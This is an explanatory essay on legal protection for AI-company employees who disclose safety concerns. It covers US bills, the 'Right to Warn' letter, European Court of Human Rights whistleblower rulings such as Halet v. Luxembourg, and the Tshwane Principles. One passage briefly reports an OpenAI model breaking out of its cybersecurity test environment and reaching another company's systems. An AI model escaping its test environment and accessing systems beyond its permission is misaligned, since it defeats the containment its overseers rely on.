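# Legal protection for AI employees who disclose safety concerns

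## What the law must decide when an AI employee speaks out

Whistleblower law, a branch of employment law, protects people who pass on information they learned at work about wrongdoing or danger. Passing it on is called disclosure, and any penalty for it, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or the loss of shares, is called retaliation. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, points out that legislators wrote most of these laws for industries whose hazards were already familiar. The laws are a poor fit for the people who build artificial intelligence.

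Suppose an engineer at an AI company is testing a model that the company will release in two weeks. She concludes from the results that it would significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Her manager has read the same results and thinks the safeguards are good enough, and either of them could be right. No law forbids the release. The engineer has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids her to reveal the results.

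### Five questions

Whether an employee of an AI company can safely speak out depends on whom the law protects, what they may disclose and to whom, what they must believe when they disclose it, and what remedy they have if the company punishes them anyway.

A statute may protect everyone who works for a company or only some of them. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, it is unclear which employees fit that description. The engineer probably does, but a colleague who maintains the computers and happens to see the same results may not. An outside contractor does not. The engineer's job creates another difficulty, because she is paid to find dangers. Some American states do not reliably protect "duty speech",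 meaning statements an employee makes as part of the job, so an employer can argue that her report was ordinary work and therefore not protected.

The second question is usually decisive for AI. Some laws protect only reports of illegal acts, and the engineer has no illegal act to report. Others also protect reports of serious danger, which American laws usually describe as a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) gives California as an example of the narrower approach and New York as an example of the wider one.

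The same paper distinguishes three channels for disclosure. The engineer can tell someone inside the company (internal), a government body (external), or the public, usually through the press (public). A law can let her choose a channel or require her to try them in order. It can also protect her when she uses one channel but not when she uses the next.

No workable law could require an employee to be certain. The common standard is reasonable belief, which means she must actually have held the belief and had adequate grounds for it at the time, even if it later proves wrong. The wording varies by statute. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, cites a federal statute under which the whistleblower must "reasonably believe" that the disclosure is evidence of a danger, and an Illinois one that uses the phrase "good faith belief". Good faith concerns the employee's honesty, and reasonableness adds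 a comparison with other people. Ganz and Koch would compare her with someone of similar expertise in the same position.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that experts' assessments of AI risk differ so much that a "substantial and specific danger" may be difficult to prove. It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. An employee would then not have to show that a catastrophe was probable. This standard is much easier to meet, and a company could fairly object that almost any sincere worry would satisfy it.

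Remedies include getting the job back, lost pay and legal costs. Who has to prove what also matters, because an employer will seldom admit that it dismissed someone for speaking out. Ganz and Koch recommend that the worker first show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then have to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

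### A right and a defence

The law can help the engineer in two ways. It can give her a right, by setting out in advance the conditions that make a disclosure a protected disclosure. If she meets them, punishing her for the disclosure is unlawful, and she or her lawyer can read the conditions before she discloses anything. Or it can give her a public-interest defence, which she uses after the company has dismissed or sued her, or a prosecutor has charged her. She then argues that the public benefit of her disclosure outweighed the harm, and a court decides whether she was allowed to make it.

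The Tshwane Principles, a set of standards on state secrecy published as the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), contain both a right and a defence. The right covers disclosures of listed categories of wrongdoing, including dangers to public health and safety. People who meet its conditions on what they believed and which channel they used should face no prosecution, civil claim or workplace penalty. The defence is for people whose disclosure missed a condition. A court then weighs the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy, considering, for example, how much the person revealed and whether the situation was urgent.

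The European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) shows how a defence can go in practice. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and disclosed fourteen confidential tax returns of multinational companies, with two covering letters. Luxembourg's courts convicted him, and in 2021 a chamber of the European Court ruled against him too. The Court's Grand Chamber reversed that ruling in February 2023, by twelve votes to five according to Voorhoof (2023). Kafteranis and Andreadakis (2023), in *Halet v Luxembourg*, put the whole legal battle at more than ten years, whereas the engineer has two weeks. The facts of Halet's case stayed the same throughout, but the judges weighed them differently.

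In that judgment, the Court declined to give a general definition of a whistleblower and kept to its "case-by-case method", which weighs six factors known as the Guja criteria. The freedom of expression it enforces is a right, but whether that right protects someone who has broken a confidence depends on how the Court weighs the factors afterwards. For that person, the right therefore works much like a defence.

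Courts may still have to rule on a disclosure even when the law grants a right to make it. A note to the Tshwane Principles says that if anyone disputes whether a belief was reasonable, a court or tribunal must decide. Under a right, the engineer has to show that she met written conditions, most of which concern things she knew or did, whereas under a defence she has to show that the disclosure did more good than harm, and some of the harm may fall on people she has never heard of.

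The main argument for fixed conditions is that any uncertainty about protection would inevitably have a chilling effect, as the group Media Defence told the European Court of Human Rights when it intervened in Halet's case. The main argument for weighing is that nobody can list every danger in advance, which has some force for a technology whose dangers are still being discovered. A third position is that confidentiality should normally prevail, with few exceptions. It starts from the duty of "loyalty, reserve and discretion" that the Court itself accepts employees owe their employer.

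### Why AI staff are a hard case

Staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, know far more about those models than any regulator does. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry, including in safety practices and testing before release. They recommended whistleblower protection as one way to give outsiders the information they lack. Wilson and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the speed of progress and partly to the shortage of technical staff in government. The same shortage can make even a legally protected disclosure useless, if the engineer sends her results to an agency where nobody can interpret them. Ganz and Koch therefore want every agency that receives such reports to have access to technical experts.

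Many of the harms that worry these employees are not illegal. The United States has whistleblower laws for industries such as aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety. As of August 2026 it had none for AI, though several bills were pending. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a real case similar to the invented one, in which an OpenAI model in a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on such legislation, said on the podcast Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that society has not yet had a chance to decide whether dangers of this kind should be against the law. Bullock thinks people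 should be able to report them in the meantime.

Remedies must also account for how AI companies pay. Ganz and Koch cite figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic, a leading developer, at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity (shares or similar holdings). An engineer who lost her equity would therefore lose roughly $245,000 to $317,000 for each year's work. These figures are rough because they cover one company and come from people who chose to report their pay. Still, a remedy that restored only her salary would leave out around half of what she stood to lose. According to the guide, American courts would probably let her recover equity, but the statutes do not explicitly provide for this. Foreign staff who are dismissed can also lose their visas, and with them the chance to pursue their claims in person.

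Finally, the information is sensitive. Details of how a model works, or of how its safeguards fail, could help a competitor or an attacker as well as warn the public. Some of the information is trade secrets, which have commercial value because they are secret and which their holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), argues that whistleblowers are especially useful where outsiders lack information, and treats intellectual property as the main barrier that keeps such information hidden. Governments have also begun to see a national interest in protecting it. In October 2026 members of both parties in Congress proposed a bill against "distillation attacks", in which an outsider trains a rival model on the outputs of an existing one. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation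 attacks*, reports that the bill targets efforts by China and other adversaries to copy American models.

Confidentiality agreements can silence employees even when disclosure would do no such damage. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees bound by these agreements may be afraid to talk even to outside reviewers the company has invited. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee from an anonymous survey who knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached agreements they had signed. Whether that belief was legally correct made little difference to what the employee did.

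### The "Right to Warn" letter

AI employees put most of these complaints on record on 4 June 2024, in an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A few weeks earlier, news had broken that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign broad promises of silence or lose their vested equity (recounted in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold, 2025). TIME counted eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind among the thirteen signatories. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

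The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of information about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work, but have only weak duties to share some of it with governments and no duty to share it with the public. Until governments oversee these companies effectively, current and former employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable". Yet confidentiality agreements stop those employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that may be failing to address them. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

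They asked companies for four commitments:

1. To make and enforce no agreement that forbids "disparagement" or criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism in which staff may raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
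4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth went furthest, but the signatories qualified it. They said staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed, but should remain free to go to the public until then.

The letter clearly answers two of the five questions, who should be able to speak and to whom. "Risk-related concerns" could cover almost anything, and the letter proposes no test of how well founded a concern must be and no remedy for an employee whose company breaks its promises. A statute has to be more exact than the promises the signatories were asking companies to make.

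### How far the European and international models reach

Neither the European Court's method nor the Tshwane Principles would help an engineer in San Francisco. The Court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that the United States has not ratified and is not bound by.

Even in Europe, the Convention affects private companies indirectly. The European Court of Human Rights tells applicants that it cannot deal with complaints against "private institutions, such as commercial companies". If the engineer worked in Paris, she would first have to take her case through the French courts to the highest level, and would then have four months from the last decision to complain against France. *The ECHR in 50 Questions*, published by the Court, says that the Court tries to deal with cases within three years but that some take longer. The Convention would help her before then, however,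 because French judges have to apply it themselves. In *Halet*, the Court also repeated that a state must in certain cases protect free expression against interference by private persons, which can include an employer.

The Tshwane Principles, which address secrecy on grounds of national security, are not legally binding. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres drafted them in consultation with more than 500 experts from over 70 countries, and finished the work in Tshwane, South Africa, in 2013. Their rules on disclosure concern "public personnel", a term that includes government contractors. It also includes employees of private bodies that perform public functions or run on substantial public funds, but only for that part of their work. If a government wrote the Principles into its law, they could therefore cover an engineer working on a defence contract but not a colleague at the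 same company building a commercial product.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has welcomed the Principles, which gives them some political weight in Europe. *Understanding the Tshwane Principles*, from their sponsor, the Open Society Justice Initiative, predicted that they would have little effect in the United States, at least in the short term. For AI staff, then, both texts matter as models. The Court's judgments show how judges can weigh a disclosure after it is made, and the Principles show what a full set of conditions fixed in advance looks like.

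## The case for weighing each disclosure: the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whistleblower cases under Article 10 of the Convention, not under a whistleblower statute. Article 10 gives everyone freedom of expression, including the freedom to pass on information, but lets states restrict that freedom for listed reasons. A company with secrets can usually rely on two of them: protecting "the reputation or rights of others" and "preventing the disclosure of information received in confidence".

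### How Article 10 works

The Court begins by asking whether anyone interfered with the person's speech, for example through a fine, a conviction or a dismissal. An interference violates Article 10 unless it meets three conditions:

1. It was "prescribed by law", meaning that it had a legal basis.
2. It pursued a legitimate aim, meaning one of the reasons listed in the article.
3. It was "necessary in a democratic society".

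In *Halet*, both sides agreed that the conviction interfered with Halet's speech. The European Court of Human Rights readily accepted that the conviction had a legal basis and that it protected PwC's reputation and rights. The remaining question was whether the conviction was necessary.

To pass this last test, the state must show a "pressing social need", give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the penalty in proportion to its aim. National courts decide first, and the Court allows them some latitude, which it calls the margin of appreciation. If they have examined the facts carefully and weighed the interests as its earlier judgments require, the Court needs strong reasons to overrule them. It therefore does not simply retry the case of a whistleblower who lost in the national courts.

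States have a duty to protect speech against private parties such as employers, which the European Court of Human Rights calls a positive obligation. In cases that rest on this duty, the Court examines how the national judges handled the dispute. In *Boronyák v. Hungary* (2024), a production company had claimed a contractual penalty from an actor who revealed his fees, and the Court asked whether Hungary's judges had properly balanced his freedom of expression against the company's commercial interests. If an AI company in Paris dismissed the engineer and French judges upheld her dismissal, the Court would ask the same question about their decision.

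Halet's case involved the state more directly, because Luxembourg had prosecuted him. But according to Yurttaguel (2024), it was the first case under the Guja criteria with a fully private employer. The earlier cases had concerned public bodies and state-owned companies.

### The six Guja criteria

Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. He gave the press two documents showing that a senior politician had interfered in criminal proceedings, and the Office dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10, according to its factsheet *Whistleblowers and freedom to impart and to receive information* (2024). In the same case, the Court set out six criteria. It considers each one separately, in no fixed order and without ranking them, and then judges them all together.

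An employee should normally report first to a superior or another competent authority, and go to the public only as a last resort. In *Guja*, the Court accepted that the internal route was unreliable. It reached a similar view in *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), about an intelligence officer who revealed irregular phone tapping. The service had no official reporting procedure, and the officer's superiors were involved in what he had found.

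*Bathellier v. France* (2010) is less encouraging for AI staff, because reporting a danger to a public authority did not protect an employee from dismissal. He worked for the energy company EDF-GDF and wrote to the prefect, the state's local representative, about dilapidated electricity networks and the risk to public safety. The company dismissed him, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint, finding that he had exaggerated and had brought in personal considerations. In *Halet*, the Court also cited the case because he knew of internal channels but did not use them and gave no convincing explanation.

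Under the authenticity criterion, the person must check the information as far as circumstances allow. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a doctor suspected that a colleague was practising euthanasia. He went outside the hospital's complaints system and lodged a criminal complaint, and the hospital dismissed him without notice. The European Court of Human Rights found no improper motive and accepted that Article 10 can protect a person whose information later proves wrong. But the doctor had negligently failed to verify his suspicion, and the accusation had damaged the reputations of the hospital and a member of its staff. The Court upheld his dismissal even though the allegation was extremely serious.

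Genuine documents make this criterion easier to meet, and nobody disputed that Halet's were genuine. The AI engineer could show that her test results were real, but not that she had interpreted them correctly. She would be safer if she had repeated the test, or at least read the complete results.

To assess good faith, the Court looks for personal gain, a grudge or some other hidden motive. In *Norman v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a prison officer had sold information to a journalist. He lost because the public interest had not been his only concern, according to *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, an overview by the Court's registry. In *Soares v. Portugal* (2016), the problem was that a corporal had relied on a mere rumour. The Court's reasoning in that case closely connected good faith with authenticity.

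The United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression argued in a 2015 report that a whistleblower's motive should not matter if they believed the information was true. The Court quoted that report in *Halet* but kept motive among its criteria. An AI employee who had quarrelled with a manager, or who left to join a competitor, should therefore expect the company to cite this as evidence of a bad motive.

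**Public interest.** In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), a geriatric nurse lodged a criminal complaint about poor care at her understaffed, state-owned employer, which dismissed her without notice. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour, reasoning that the patients often could not defend their own rights and that nursing staff would be the first to notice problems. AI staff who see test results before anyone outside the company are in much the same position.

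**Detriment** is the harm that the disclosure caused. The Court accepted that the nurse's complaint damaged her employer's reputation and business interests, but found that the public's interest in knowing about the care was greater. In *Bucur and Toma*, it likewise held that exposing illegal activity mattered more than maintaining public confidence in the intelligence service.

**Severity of the sanction.** Dismissal without notice is the heaviest penalty in labour law, and the Court considers its deterrent effect on colleagues as well as its effect on the person dismissed. An applicant can win on this criterion even after losing on the others. In *Marchenko v. Ukraine* (2009), a teacher publicly accused his school's director of misappropriating funds, without enough proof. The Court considered his conviction for defamation justified, but found a violation because his suspended one-year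 prison sentence was excessive.

### *Halet v. Luxembourg*

For years Luxembourg's tax authorities approved very favourable arrangements for multinational companies, and PwC requested many of these approvals for its clients. In October 2010, the day before he left the firm, an auditor whom the Court calls A.D. copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents. He later gave them to a journalist, and a television programme about them aired in May 2012. Halet contacted the journalist that month and offered more documents. Between October and December he handed over sixteen through the drafts folder of an email account they shared.

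PwC traced the documents to Halet and dismissed him, with notice, in December 2014. Under a settlement, it claimed a symbolic one euro from him but gained the right to register a mortgage of EUR 10 million on his assets. In 2016 a court convicted him of criminal offences including theft from his employer and breach of professional secrecy, and gave him a nine-month suspended prison sentence and a fine of EUR 1,000. The Court of Appeal removed the prison sentence in 2017 but kept the fine.

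The Court of Appeal had applied the Guja criteria. It accepted that the documents were authentic, that Halet had acted in good faith, that the subject was of public interest, and that the media were the only realistic channel. But it ruled against him on the balance between the disclosure's benefit and its harm. A.D.'s documents had already started the public debate, and the judges found that Halet's added nothing "essential, new and previously unknown".

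In May 2021 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights agreed, by five votes to two. It held that the public interest in the documents was too slight to outweigh the harm to PwC. It also thought the fine was fairly mild and had no real deterrent effect. The Grand Chamber then weighed the case again and reached a different result.

| | Luxembourg's Court of Appeal, 2017 | Grand Chamber, 2023 |
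|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the disclosure | Useful to the journalist, but of limited relevance to a debate already under way | Fresh insight into the taxes of well-known companies, in documents that any taxpayer could understand |
| Harm | Damage to PwC's image and loss of confidence in it | Damage to PwC's reputation, damage to its clients, the theft of data, and the breach of professional secrecy |
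| Penalty | A fine only, because of his honourable motives | Dismissal, prosecution and a fine, with a combined deterrent effect on others |
| Result | The harm was greater | The benefit was greater |

The Grand Chamber disagreed with how the Luxembourg Court of Appeal had assessed both the benefit and the harm of the disclosure. On the benefit, it held that a public debate can continue and draw on new information, and that people sometimes have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts. The Court of Appeal had given the tax returns less weight because Halet chose them for how well known the companies were. The Grand Chamber thought this was relevant, since most people cannot follow a complex financial structure but can understand a tax return from a company they know.

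In assessing the harm, the Court of Appeal had considered only the harm to PwC and had left out the clients, the theft and the breach of secrecy. It had not explained how badly the firm had suffered or why this outweighed the public interest. The Grand Chamber accepted that PwC's reputation had suffered but saw no proof of lasting damage. According to press reports, the firm's turnover and workforce had grown after one difficult year.

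All the factors the domestic courts omitted would have counted against Halet. Their omission helped him because it made the domestic balancing defective, which allowed the European Court of Human Rights to do the weighing itself. The Court considered every omitted factor and still decided for him. Four of the five dissenting judges found this surprising, given how much the majority had added to the harm side of the balance. The majority explained its decision briefly, relying mainly on the importance of the European debate on corporate tax. It called Halet's contribution to that debate "essential", although the Court of Appeal had found that it was not.

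Once the balance favoured Halet, the size of the fine hardly mattered, because the Grand Chamber held that the judgment against a person is what counts, even if the penalty is minor. The four dissenters objected that this gave the severity of the sanction no independent role.

Halet received EUR 15,000 in damages and EUR 40,000 towards costs. He had claimed about EUR 77,000 in costs alone, so by his own figures the total award was about EUR 22,000 less than his costs. The judgment did not order PwC to take him back.

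Reinstatement can also be temporary. After the 2008 judgment, Moldova's courts ordered the Prosecutor General's Office to reinstate Guja, but the office dismissed him again ten days after he returned. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights found a second violation and described the new dismissal as continued retaliation for his 2003 disclosure.

### What the judgment would mean for AI staff

Article 10 can still protect the engineer if the model her company is about to release is lawful, but the lawfulness of the release affects how much weight her disclosure carries. In *Halet*, the European Court of Human Rights explained that the public interest is strongest in information about unlawful acts, weaker for acts that are lawful but "reprehensible", and weakest for matters that merely provoke a debate about whether the public is being harmed.

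The employee would say that releasing a model which could help someone make a biological weapon is reprehensible. Her manager, who trusts the safeguards, would say that the release is at most a matter for debate. Both positions are arguable because the Court has not defined "reprehensible". Her best precedent is *Heinisch*, which the Court cites to show that information about lawful but reprehensible conduct can be particularly important, especially where it helps to protect vulnerable people.

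The company might also argue that matters of debate do not count when they concern a private business, because the Court described this category as information on how public authorities function. But the Court later added that the conduct of companies, such as their commercial practices, can also be of public interest. The dissenters objected to the category, but they understood it to extend to private parties, which would help the engineer.

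The Court's decision to count every harm is likely to matter more for AI than it did for tax returns. In earlier judgments, the Court mainly considered damage to the employer. After *Halet*, judges must also consider harm to third parties and the public. If the engineer gave a newspaper her complete results, they might include details useful to the people she is worried about, and a court could weigh that danger against her. A short summary would do less harm, as would a confidential report to a government body with the expertise to read it. The wider test therefore gives her a reason to reveal no more than her warning requires.

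The judgment gives employees more freedom in choosing where to disclose. Tax optimisation was PwC's ordinary business and was legal in Luxembourg, so Halet had no wrongdoing to report to his managers and no reason to think they would stop. The Court held that in such a situation an employee may disclose externally at once, and to the media where necessary. The lawfulness of the conduct therefore reduces the weight of the disclosure but makes it easier to justify going public.

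The engineer probably could not rely on this exception. Releasing models is her company's normal business, but she objects to only one release, and her managers could delay it or improve the safeguards. A court might well expect her to ask them first. The reasoning better fits a colleague who thinks the company should not be building such systems at all, because an internal complaint is unlikely to persuade a company to abandon its main activity. The engineer would have to rely on the Court's other exceptions, which apply where the internal channel does not work or where using it would expose her to retaliation.

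### Judgments since *Halet*

The latest rulings in the registry's overview, last updated in February 2026, are from 2024. *Boronyák* is the most useful of them for AI staff because it concerns a confidentiality clause.

Gergely Boronyák acted in a television series that a private company produced with public money. His contract forbade him to reveal business information and set a penalty of 10 million forints (about EUR 26,000), more than sixteen times his fixed monthly fee. After the series ended, he told an investigative website what he had earned. The company sued for the full penalty and won, although the Hungarian courts did not find that the interview had disrupted its business.

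The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation. Boronyák had agreed to the clause voluntarily, and disclosing his fees exposed nothing unlawful or reprehensible. The public could also request the information from the bodies managing state money, which Hungarian law required to release it, and a court had already ordered one of them to do so. The judges remarked that the penalty could appear high but accepted the Hungarian courts' refusal to reduce it.

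The Court did not treat Boronyák's case as a whistleblowing case. He was not one of a few people who knew what was happening, and he did not claim to be exposing wrongdoing. Strasbourg Observers' *Legal criteria for the primacy of business confidentiality* (2024) says the judgment is important because of the kind of contract involved. Boronyák was not formally an employee, but the Court still gave weight to his duty of discretion to the company and his economic dependence on it.

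An AI company could cite *Boronyák* to show that a confidentiality clause can outlast the contract and be expensive to break, even without proof of damage. The engineer could answer that she is one of the few people who know about a danger, and that the public has no other way to learn of it. She could also point out that the Court did not treat the signature as decisive. It approved of the Hungarian judges because they had considered the clause's effect on free speech instead of enforcing it automatically.

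The European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result in *Hrachya Harutyunyan v. Armenia* (August 2024). Harutyunyan had just left an electricity company when it invited people to report misconduct and promised them confidentiality. He accused a former colleague of corruption. Someone disclosed the report to the colleague, who sued for defamation and won damages so large that the authorities seized Harutyunyan's flat and car for auction. The Court found a violation because the Armenian courts had treated the dispute as ordinary defamation, although his arguments matched the whistleblower criteria. The ruling helps AI staff who have already resigned. It also means that courts should apply the whistleblower criteria when a person's arguments match them, even if the person does not use the correct legal term.

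The European Court of Human Rights lists three more rulings from 2024:

- In *Aghajanyan v. Armenia*, a private chemical factory dismissed a senior researcher without notice after he gave a journalist sensitive information about it. The Court found a violation without deciding whether this was whistleblowing.
- In *Gadzhiyev and Gostev v. Russia*, a police officer and a Moscow Metro employee lost their jobs for publicly criticising their departments. The Court found a violation and took its whistleblower case-law into account.
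- In *Afgan Mammadov v. Azerbaijan*, a lawyer faced disbarment after joining colleagues in a complaint about the director of their law firm. The Court found no violation.

*Aghajanyan* is probably the closest of these to an AI case, since it involves a researcher, a private company and the press.

### Why weigh each case?

When Halet was on trial, Luxembourg had one whistleblower provision in its Labour Code and another in its law on the financial sector, but the Court of Appeal held that neither applied to him. Article 10 was the only whistleblower protection he could invoke, and it was available because it does not depend on legislators having listed the subject in advance. The tax practices he exposed were legal, so a law limited to illegal conduct would not have helped him either.

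AI staff are likely to face the same problem when a test reveals a danger that no legislature has listed. Under the Court's method, the employee has to persuade a judge that the public had good reason to know about the danger, even if it fits no statutory category.

Weighing each disclosure also lets a court consider its effects. Two employees might warn of the same flaw, one in a careful summary and the other by publishing the full technical record on the internet. If legal protection depended only on what the employees believed and whom they told, the law could overlook this difference. A court that weighs each disclosure can take it into account, and can also reduce an excessive penalty without approving of the disclosure, as in *Marchenko*.

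The criteria give national judges some guidance. Luxembourg's courts applied them in A.D.'s case and acquitted him over the documents he gave the journalist, without any ruling from Strasbourg in his case. The country's highest court held that the defence must cover taking the documents as well as handing them over, because otherwise the protection would be useless. Luxembourg's government told the European Court of Human Rights that the criteria gave national courts enough guidance. Whistleblower Netzwerk, which intervened in the case and wanted stronger protection, also said that the criteria had provided legal certainty for years.

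### Can an employee predict the result?

Halet's case is the main evidence that an employee cannot predict how judges will weigh her disclosure. Across the two Strasbourg rulings, judges cast twenty-four votes on the same facts, fourteen for him and ten against. Lawyers and judges also disagree about which ruling broke with precedent. Yurttaguel considers the 2021 ruling at odds with earlier judgments. Four dissenting judges say that the Grand Chamber's later ruling departed from those judgments, and that Luxembourg's judges had faithfully applied the law as it then stood.

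Groups that intervened in the case objected to requiring that disclosed information be "essential, new and previously unknown". La Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte cited sociological research showing that whistleblower protection works only if people can understand and predict it, and argued that the requirement would prevent both. Whistleblower Netzwerk said the requirement would replace the whistleblower's view at the time with a judgment made in hindsight. This is a strong objection, because an employee usually cannot know what a journalist already has or what others are about to reveal. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that the Luxembourg court had read the public interest too narrowly, but it still left judges to weigh each disclosure.

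Halet asked the Court for a firmer rule, but it rejected all three parts of his proposal. He wanted the Court to define a whistleblower as, roughly, someone whom an employer or the state punishes for breaking a duty of loyalty to reveal wrongdoing that could harm the public. He also wanted a presumption in favour of anyone who met that definition, and he wanted the Court to stop considering harm to the employer.

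The Court's refusal to define a whistleblower can help some workers. Because the Court looks at the actual working relationship and not at a person's legal status, a contractor at an AI company could qualify where a statute limited to employees would exclude her. But the Court still decides that certain people are not whistleblowers, as it did in *Norman* and *Boronyák*, and it takes reading dozens of judgments to work out where the line falls. People who don't count as whistleblowers can still win under the ordinary rules on free speech, as a bank employee did in *Herbai v. Hungary* (2019) after writing articles on personnel management that exposed no wrongdoing.

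Both people who want more disclosure and people who want less object to the uncertainty in the Court's method. The dissenting judges thought the protection had become too wide. They complained that almost anything could count as a matter of debate, even a politician's health or bank balance. In their view, neither a potential whistleblower nor a prosecutor could now tell what the law allowed, and employers could no longer trust their staff to keep secrets.

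Some of the six criteria are more uncertain than others. In *Halet*, the parties agreed about the channel, the authenticity of the documents, Halet's good faith and the existence of a public interest. They disagreed about how much that interest weighed against the harm, and about the penalty. The engineer can do much to strengthen her position by checking her results, raising them with her managers if there is time, keeping technical details out of her warning and taking no money for it. But she cannot find out before the release how much a judge, perhaps years later, will value her warning.

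## The case for conditions fixed in advance: the Tshwane Principles

If a government wrote the Tshwane Principles into its law, a court would start by asking whether the engineer had met a written list of conditions, not how valuable her warning was.

### Standing and reach

The Principles are not binding, but the Open Society Justice Initiative expects them to persuade governments because they reflect existing law and practice and respected institutions support them. PACE cannot oblige governments to act on the Principles, but in October 2013, four months after publication, it urged the Council of Europe's 47 member states to take them "into account in modernizing their legislation and practice", according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Council of Europe Parliamentarians Endorse Tshwane Principals* (2013).

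A consultant hired directly by a defence ministry would clearly count as "public personnel". An engineer employed by an AI company would probably count only for her government work. This limit is awkward for AI because a company may sell the same model to the army and to the public. If she found a danger while testing the shared model, the company could argue that she was doing commercial work, and the definition does not settle whether she would count.

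Under Principle 1, a business may invoke national security only if a public authority responsible for it has authorised or confirmed the claim, so a company with defence contracts could not silence her simply by making the claim itself.

### The right, condition by condition

Principle 37 lists eleven categories of wrongdoing. Some concern breaches of law: criminal offences, corruption, miscarriages of justice, and violations of human rights or of the laws of war. Others are abuse of public office, mismanagement or waste of resources, dangers to the environment, and "dangers to public health and safety". The last two are deliberately concealing any of these and retaliating against someone for disclosing them.

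The principle lists danger to public safety as a separate category, so the engineer would not have to identify a law that her company had broken. She also would not have to wait for the release, because the principle covers wrongdoing that is likely to occur. Unlike most American laws, it does not require the danger to be substantial or specific.

Under Principle 38, she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information "tends to show" wrongdoing in one of these categories. She does not have to supply supporting evidence, and her motive is irrelevant unless someone proves that she knew the disclosure was untrue. Buckland and Wills (2013), who helped to draft rules of this kind, explain in *Whistleblowing in the Security Sector* that a police officer may loathe a superior and still have accurate information about what the superior did. If courts may examine motives, people with something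 to report will also worry about being cross-examined on their character. The British charity Public Concern at Work argued for years that a good-faith requirement tempted lawyers to dispute motives in every case, and Parliament amended the law in 2013.

The Tshwane Principles do not demand proof, for practical reasons. An employee who has to prove her case may take files she has no right to hold. She may also spoil evidence that investigators need, or alert the people she suspects, who can then destroy it. An AI company also has reason to prefer this rule, because it would not want a worried engineer to copy test records onto her own laptop.

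Principle 39 requires public authorities to set up internal procedures for disclosures, but staff may go straight to an oversight body instead. The body must be independent of the executive and have the power to demand documents and testimony. It must investigate within a period fixed by law or pass the matter to someone who can. It must protect the whistleblower's identity and tell her how the investigation is going. Under Principle 32, giving information to an oversight body does not breach any secrecy law or confidentiality contract.

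This would be the engineer's safest route. Nobody would ask whether her report did more good than harm, and she would not have to limit it to the minimum necessary. But the body has to exist, and someone there has to understand her results.

Going to the press is harder. Principle 40 protects a public disclosure only in one of four situations:

1. She had already reported much the same information internally or to an oversight body, and it failed to investigate effectively or reached no reasonable outcome within a reasonable period set by law.
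2. She reasonably believed that reporting there carried a significant risk of retaliation, interference with a witness, or the loss of evidence.
3. There was no body to report to.
4. The disclosure concerned conduct that "constituted a serious and imminent risk of danger" to people's life, health and safety, or to the environment.

She must also have disclosed only as much as was reasonably necessary and reasonably believed that the public interest in the information outweighed any harm to the public interest from disclosing it. Under a note to the principle, she keeps her protection even if she included irrelevant documents, unless the harm outweighs any public interest in the disclosure.

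With two weeks to go, the engineer would probably rely on the exception for imminent danger. The exception for retaliation requires only a reasonable belief, but this one requires that the conduct actually "constituted" the risk. If the model proved harmless, the company could argue that there had been no such risk and that she should have reported internally first. It could also argue that the release was imminent but any attack was years away. A court might answer that reasonable grounds are enough here too, because Principle 38 sets that standard for disclosures in general. A legislature that borrowed the text should write that standard into the exception.

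Some summaries of the Principles differ from the text. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Call for protection of ‘whistleblowers’ who reveal state wrongdoing* (2013) describes protection for people who acted in good faith and followed procedures, and the Justice Initiative's own briefing uses almost the same wording. Principle 38 requires good faith only to the extent that it excludes knowing falsehoods. Birchall's *Whistleblowers and Secrets* mentions the duty to try official channels where an effective one exists but omits the exception for imminent danger. A law based on any of these summaries could protect fewer people than the Principles themselves would.

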